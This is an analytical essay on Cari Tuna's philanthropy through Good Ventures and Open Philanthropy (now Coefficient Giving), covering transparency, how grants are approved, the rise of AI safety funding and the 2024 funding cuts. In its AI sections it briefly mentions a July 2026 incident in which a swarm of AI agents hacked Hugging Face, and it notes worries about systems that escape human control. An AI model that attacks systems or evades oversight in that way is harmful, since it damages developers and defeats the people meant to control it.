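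Publishing could also do harm. Details of a policy campaign might help its opponents prepare, and some causes carried a risk of harassment. Karnofsky worried that people would misread the work on AI as either hostile to technology or obsessed with it. He argued that GiveWell was different because it exists to make recommendations to the public and needs to show why people should follow them.

The final reason was that program officers had stopped writing a single document for both colleagues and the public. They now wrote only the internal version, and other staff wrote the public one. This made grantmaking faster, but public writing now did less to make staff check their own thinking, which had been the first benefit Karnofsky listed in 2014.

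These are good reasons for keeping quiet about some grants, especially in politics. The point about criticism is weaker, because readers who are told less will have less to say. Karnofsky promised to keep publishing annual reviews, some detailed write-ups, and a database with the date, amount and recipient of nearly every grant. He believed this was still far more than other funders shared.

Tuna was writing less by then. The index of Give & Learn lists about 15 posts by her between June 2012 and December 2014, and none after that. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote most of the later entries on the Good Ventures blog. The foundation's newer page, *Speaking & Writing*, lists two of her talks and an essay by Moskovitz.

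By 2025 openness was no longer central to the organisation's identity. The communications director recalled that staff had once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and wrote that such "radical transparency didn't scale well". Coefficient Giving still lists openness as one of its values, but each fund now has its own set of featured grants instead of sharing one central database. In 2016 Karnofsky had relied on that database to cover grants without a write-up.

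Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, praised GiveWell's early transparency under Karnofsky in a 2026 conversation published by his interviewer, Austin Chen. He said it had helped Moskovitz trust the people there with much larger sums. Tuna's 2011 post supports this, since GiveWell's "commitment to transparency" was one of the first things that struck her. Habryka then said that "they" had largely abandoned this approach. He had just mentioned Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, so he probably meant them and not today's GiveWell.

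Later in the conversation, he said more clearly that Coefficient Giving's staff had "completely stopped" publishing their ideas the way Karnofsky and the researcher Joe Carlsmith used to. Chen warns that the AI-edited transcript sometimes distorts what the speakers meant, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

Habryka's underlying argument is that rich donors struggle to tell whether an adviser is serving their interests or the adviser's own. Published reasoning helps because outsiders can check it. He has a stake in this, since he was planning a rival funding platform that would require less trust. "Completely" is also too strong, because Berger gives a good deal of candid reasoning in his letter and admits that he had repeatedly expected AI progress to slow down.

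But the letter partly supports Habryka. Berger reported that Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, three long-serving staff members who worked on big-picture AI strategy, had left in 2025. He was glad that other organisations could now support such work, but he felt a growing need for researchers who could turn it into plans for grants.

A donor who joins one of the new funds can presumably ask the staff to explain their choices, but small donors and outside critics have to rely on what Coefficient Giving decides to publish.

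## How far does she let staff decide, and what did that mean for AI?

Tuna thinks a donor should hire people who know a field well and let them lead, even in directions she wouldn't have chosen herself. She told Stanford PACS in 2026 that she trusts grantmakers' judgment because they are "closest to the work" and can best spot its risks and opportunities. Asked what she had changed her mind about, she said she now puts much more weight on letting the people who understand a problem best set the direction. Her example was AI, which her colleagues took seriously years before she felt the same urgency.

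Tuna's staff have a lot of freedom, but the money still belongs to her and her husband, and they set the limits. In 2024, Good Ventures stopped paying for several kinds of work that staff wanted to fund.

### Who approves a grant

Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, compared three ways a donor can handle a proposal for research into new malaria treatments:

- The donor can have a program officer find the project and then judge it herself. But she knows less about malaria than the officer does, so the officer may bring her the ideas that are easiest to justify instead of the best ones.
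- She can set fixed criteria and have a panel score each proposal, as the NIH often does. This guards against favouritism, but it is slow, and applicants learn to write for the scoring system.
- She can pick someone she trusts and mostly follow their advice.

Karnofsky thought the third way was best for a funder looking for a few big successes, but he also saw risks. He knew of no quick and reliable way to judge people, and someone with that much freedom might favour friends. A donor who simply hired the most impressive people would probably end up funding fields that were already popular.

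He and Tuna therefore trusted their program officers but kept questioning them. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner described the early steps of the process, which she managed. Karnofsky explained the later steps to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, an episode of a careers podcast whose largest funder was Good Ventures.

1. The program officer hears about a possible grant, or goes looking for one, and decides whether to pursue it.
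2. After a first look, the officer asks senior staff for permission to express "strong interest". This keeps a charity from spending weeks on a proposal that has no chance.
3. The officer settles the details with the charity and completes an internal write-up. It has to include predictions with probabilities, a way to tell whether the grant is working, and the best case against making it.
4. Karnofsky and Tuna question the write-up and then approve or refuse the grant.

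Legally, even this approval was only a recommendation, because from mid-2015 most of the money sat in a donor-advised fund.

Tuna was both the donor and, as Open Philanthropy's president at the time, one of the two people who approved grants. At a public event, Karnofsky described the test for a good grant as whether he and Tuna would make it with their own money, then joked, "It's Cari's money" (Open Philanthropy, *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017*, 2017).

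### The 50/40/10 rule

Karnofsky and Tuna used a rule of thumb for how often a program officer had to convince them. It applied to dollars, not to the number of grants. For an officer with $20 million to give away, it worked out like this:

| Share of the portfolio | What Karnofsky and Tuna had to think | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | We understand the case and would make this grant ourselves | $10 million |
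| 40% | We aren't convinced, but could imagine being convinced if we knew more | $8 million |
| 10% | We don't see the case, and will make the grant anyway | $2 million |

The 50% was a minimum and the 10% a maximum. Because the rule counted dollars, this officer could make ten baffling grants of $200,000 each, but not one of $3 million. Grants in the last group went through a much shorter approval process, with basic checks for possible risks to Open Philanthropy.

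Karnofsky didn't want the whole organisation to depend on ideas that an officer could explain to non-experts, "which Cari and I are". The first half of the portfolio let the two of them keep checking whether an officer deserved their confidence. Because this check depended on the officer persuading them, it could miss an officer who was persuasive but wrong.

It isn't clear how long Tuna kept approving grants herself. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Gunther listed Berger as a third person officers had to convince in 2018. An earlier version of Toner's page on Open Philanthropy's website named "Holden and Cari" in the rule, while the current version has "senior staff". Tuna credits Berger with deciding to rename the organisation.

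Program officers never decided how much money their cause would get. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), a conversation with MacAskill, Karnofsky explained why dividing money between causes was so hard. If a chicken's experience matters 1% as much as a human's, he said, then by the numbers all the money should go to farm animals and none to bed nets. If it matters 0.001% as much, the reverse is true. Work on catastrophic risks raises the same problem, because the right amount to give depends on how many people will live in the future.

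The leadership didn't want to allocate all the money based on one such guess, so it planned to divide it into several pots, each based on different assumptions. Lewis Bollard could choose among campaigns for chickens, but the people above him decided how large his budget was relative to the AI budget.

### How AI became a priority

In 2014 AI was one entry on a list of possible global catastrophes, along with asteroids, pandemics and geomagnetic storms. Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant of more than $1 million in 2015, to the Future of Life Institute. The grant supported what Toner called the first dedicated round of academic grants in a new field.

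Tuna spent those years mostly on global health, where her "heart was" and where the work felt tangible. She was glad colleagues were working on AI, but she didn't fully share their urgency. She told Stanford PACS that no single argument changed her mind. She watched AI progress speed up year after year and trusted the colleagues following it most closely. She doesn't say when her view changed or which advances mattered most to her.

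Karnofsky moved much earlier. By 2018 he had raised his estimate of the risks' importance, and he told Gunther there was at least a 10% chance of advanced general AI within 20 years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit lab, and Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board.

AI is an odd example of Tuna trusting program officers, because she was following the judgment of a close partner, Karnofsky, at least as much as that of outside experts. In criminal justice, Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn from the American Civil Liberties Union, and she set the strategy. In AI, Karnofsky was one of the strongest advocates and also approved the grants. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had written his thesis on the importance of the far future, led much of the work on catastrophic risks. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy was still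 trying to hire three specialist AI researchers.

AI safety funding was small at first. Gunther counted about $51 million by 2018, more than half of which was the grant to OpenAI. TIME put the total at roughly $400 million in September 2024, and the Associated Press put it at more than $580 million in November 2025.

Spending has since risen much faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

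TIME's $400 million plus the 2025 commitments comes to about $750 million, well above the Associated Press (AP) total. The AP may have counted only money already paid out, or fewer kinds of grants.

Tuna says she feels as much urgency about global health as before, and Coefficient Giving's funding supports her claim. On 23 July 2026, it announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, according to the EA Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. That was far more than it had earlier committed for the year.

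In 2018 Karnofsky expected charities recommended by GiveWell to end up with about 10% of Open Philanthropy's giving, down from 37% in 2017. Coefficient Giving would have to give away $10 billion for $1 billion to be 10% of the total. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on track to give $2 billion.

Tuna divides the AI safety work into three parts. The first is finding out what the most advanced systems can do, for example by testing whether they could help with cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. She also includes journalism that informs the public about where AI is heading. The second is developing technical and political safeguards against the worst outcomes. Her examples are research on detecting "misaligned" behaviour, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions, and policy think tanks.

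The third part is training people to work on these problems in government, universities and civil society. The AI Fellows Program, which Karnofsky described in 2018, was an early version. It funded fellowships for promising young AI scientists, partly to show others in the field that working on safety was a good career move.

### Extreme dangers and present harms

TIME reported in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had drawn scrutiny for prioritizing AI's most extreme dangers, such as systems that help terrorists or escape human control, over existing harms such as bias. Tuna replied by email, "Today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks," and said she was proud to support research into how these systems work and how to make them reliable.

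This is a reasonable point about technical research. If nobody understands why a system treats one group of job applicants worse than another, nobody can be sure how it will behave when the stakes are higher. Better tools for looking inside the system could help with both problems. But the reply doesn't address most of what critics want from a funder of work on bias, such as help for people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a loan.

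Tuna gave the Associated Press a more direct answer a year later. She said that bias and job disruption deserve attention, but that her funder's "comparative advantage" lies in helping to make increasingly capable systems safe and beneficial. Economists use that term for what someone does best relative to the other things they could do. By using it, Tuna accepted that there is a trade-off and defended her choice.

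The defence is fairly good. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had worked on catastrophic AI risks for ten years, and few other funders had done so for as long. Moving its specialists to employment law would waste that experience. But Tuna and her colleagues created much of this advantage when they chose which specialists to hire, so it justifies continuing the work better than it justifies the decision to start.

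Her other argument, about incentives, doesn't settle the matter either. She told Stanford PACS that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reasons to make it safe. That is a good case for philanthropy in AI, but it also applies to some present harms. A company that sells biased hiring software may have little reason to fix it if the rejected applicants never learn of the bias.

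Coefficient Giving has since broadened its AI work a little. In June 2026 Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) alerted researchers to a $10–30 million call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call covers risks as well as benefits and isn't meant for building new AI tools. Even at $30 million, it would be about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year.

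### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and would not add new causes in the near term by default. The cuts were less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said rapid growth had "stretched us too thin" and it wanted fewer strategies, on which its leaders felt "more bought in". Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

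Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it wouldn't fund. A commenter on the EA Forum post *An update from Good Ventures* named wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and "digital minds", meaning research into whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. In the post itself, Open Philanthropy said its staff had wanted to explore digital minds but Good Ventures wouldn't fund it.

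The cuts were small for Good Ventures but large for some grantees. A staff member at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that funding in the areas Good Ventures left had supported much of the organisation's work over the previous 18 months. Another funder, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect research through 2026. Other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

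Moskovitz gave the fullest explanation, in comments on the forum. He said that every cause took some of his energy, which was harder to spare when he lacked conviction. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't persuaded it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He had also paid for events or platforms that hosted people he loathed, and he felt responsible for that. "I do want agency over our grants," he wrote. He had deferred to others for a long time, "until it became too much".

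Another comment in the discussion is blunter: "I don't sufficiently trust OPs [Open Philanthropy's] judgement either". The copy of the discussion has no author names, but the comment is almost certainly Dustin Moskovitz's. It replies to a suggestion that he let Open Philanthropy decide, and another reader then thanks "Dustin" for being so candid.

These are Moskovitz's reasons, and Tuna may not share all of them. But she chairs Good Ventures, and its statement represents its leaders' views. In her 2026 interview, she praises the freedom she gives staff but doesn't mention the cuts.

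The 2024 cuts seem especially hard to reconcile with the 50/40/10 rule. In 2017 Karnofsky said that he and Tuna would defer to staff on 10% of a portfolio even if they couldn't see the case for it at all. Each cut affected less than 10% of a focus area, so on size alone an officer could have put insect welfare into that share. The rule may have changed by then, and it always had an exception for grants with serious downsides, which could cover Moskovitz's worries. But the 10% was meant for grants like these, which a specialist believed in and the donors didn't.

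Moskovitz denied having structural control of Open Philanthropy. He said his power came from the lack of other donors, and that he would happily leave its board. He is partly right, since staff can take a grant he dislikes to another donor, but about four-fifths of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 still came from Good Ventures. A small, unpopular cause could easily lose almost all its funding if one donor withdrew.

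Habryka goes further in the podcast interview *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, arguing that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, a project had to be obviously safe, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka's own organisation lost funding, and the hosts admit that the interview is one-sided. One reader replied that Moskovitz had repeatedly denied that reputation was his only concern, and had also talked about energy, stress and responsibility.

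Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. It was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants case by case. By September 2026 Smith could mention Coefficient Giving's support for shrimp welfare, though other donors may have paid for it. Staff can evidently win some arguments with Good Ventures, even after it has said no.

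### Is it good evidence that her staff agree?

Tuna gives two reasons for changing her mind on AI: progress in AI and her trust in her colleagues. The first is stronger evidence, because nobody at Open Philanthropy could fake it, whereas she helped choose her colleagues. Karnofsky wrote that their ideal was to find people who would decide "as we would", given more time and expertise. That is a sensible way to hire, but it partly explains why she and her staff would later agree.

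Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a risk is urgent, and she asks a specialist she hired to work on it. He already believed in the risk when he took the job, so he has a 95% chance of calling it urgent if it is and an 85% chance if it isn't. If he calls it urgent, she should raise her estimate only to about 53%. Now suppose she instead asks a sceptic, who has a 60% chance of calling it urgent if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the sceptic calls it urgent, she should raise her estimate from 50% to about 86%. The specialist is still the better person to ask about which research to fund.

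By this standard, Berger's view is useful evidence. According to Smith, Berger joined to research global health and was a bit sceptical of the AI work, but he now thinks the early bets "look quite prescient". But he also runs the organisation that made those bets and had worked with Karnofsky and Tuna for years.

Critics have long worried that the staff were too similar. Gunther found in 2018 that most were in their 20s and 30s with degrees from elite colleges, and that many shared Karnofsky's devotion to effective altruism. Jon Behar, a former GiveWell board member, saw "a lot of red flags" in the movement's lack of experience and of other perspectives. A commenter on Habryka's interview argued that donors who can't judge unusual projects will hire evaluators who end up pleasing the donors.

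AI is a partial counterexample, since it didn't appeal to Tuna at first. But funders have trouble getting honest criticism. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris a joke that philanthropists never tell a bad joke again, because everyone wants their money and so laughs.

Tuna could judge officers better by their internal write-ups than by whether she agreed with them. Officers had to attach probabilities to their predictions before a grant began, so she could later compare the forecasts with what happened. An officer whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time has earned some trust, whatever the donor thought of the cause.

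Events have so far supported the forecast that AI would matter. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for developers. Smith reports that OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a safety group, to help analyse the breach. That is a good sign for Coefficient Giving, which had helped to start Redwood and had given it a $36 million grant the previous November.

It is much harder to tell whether the grants have made a catastrophe less likely. The $30 million for OpenAI came with a board seat for Karnofsky, which may have given him some influence over safety at the lab that later released ChatGPT. But he had warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions, and OpenAI became one of the main competitors in that race.
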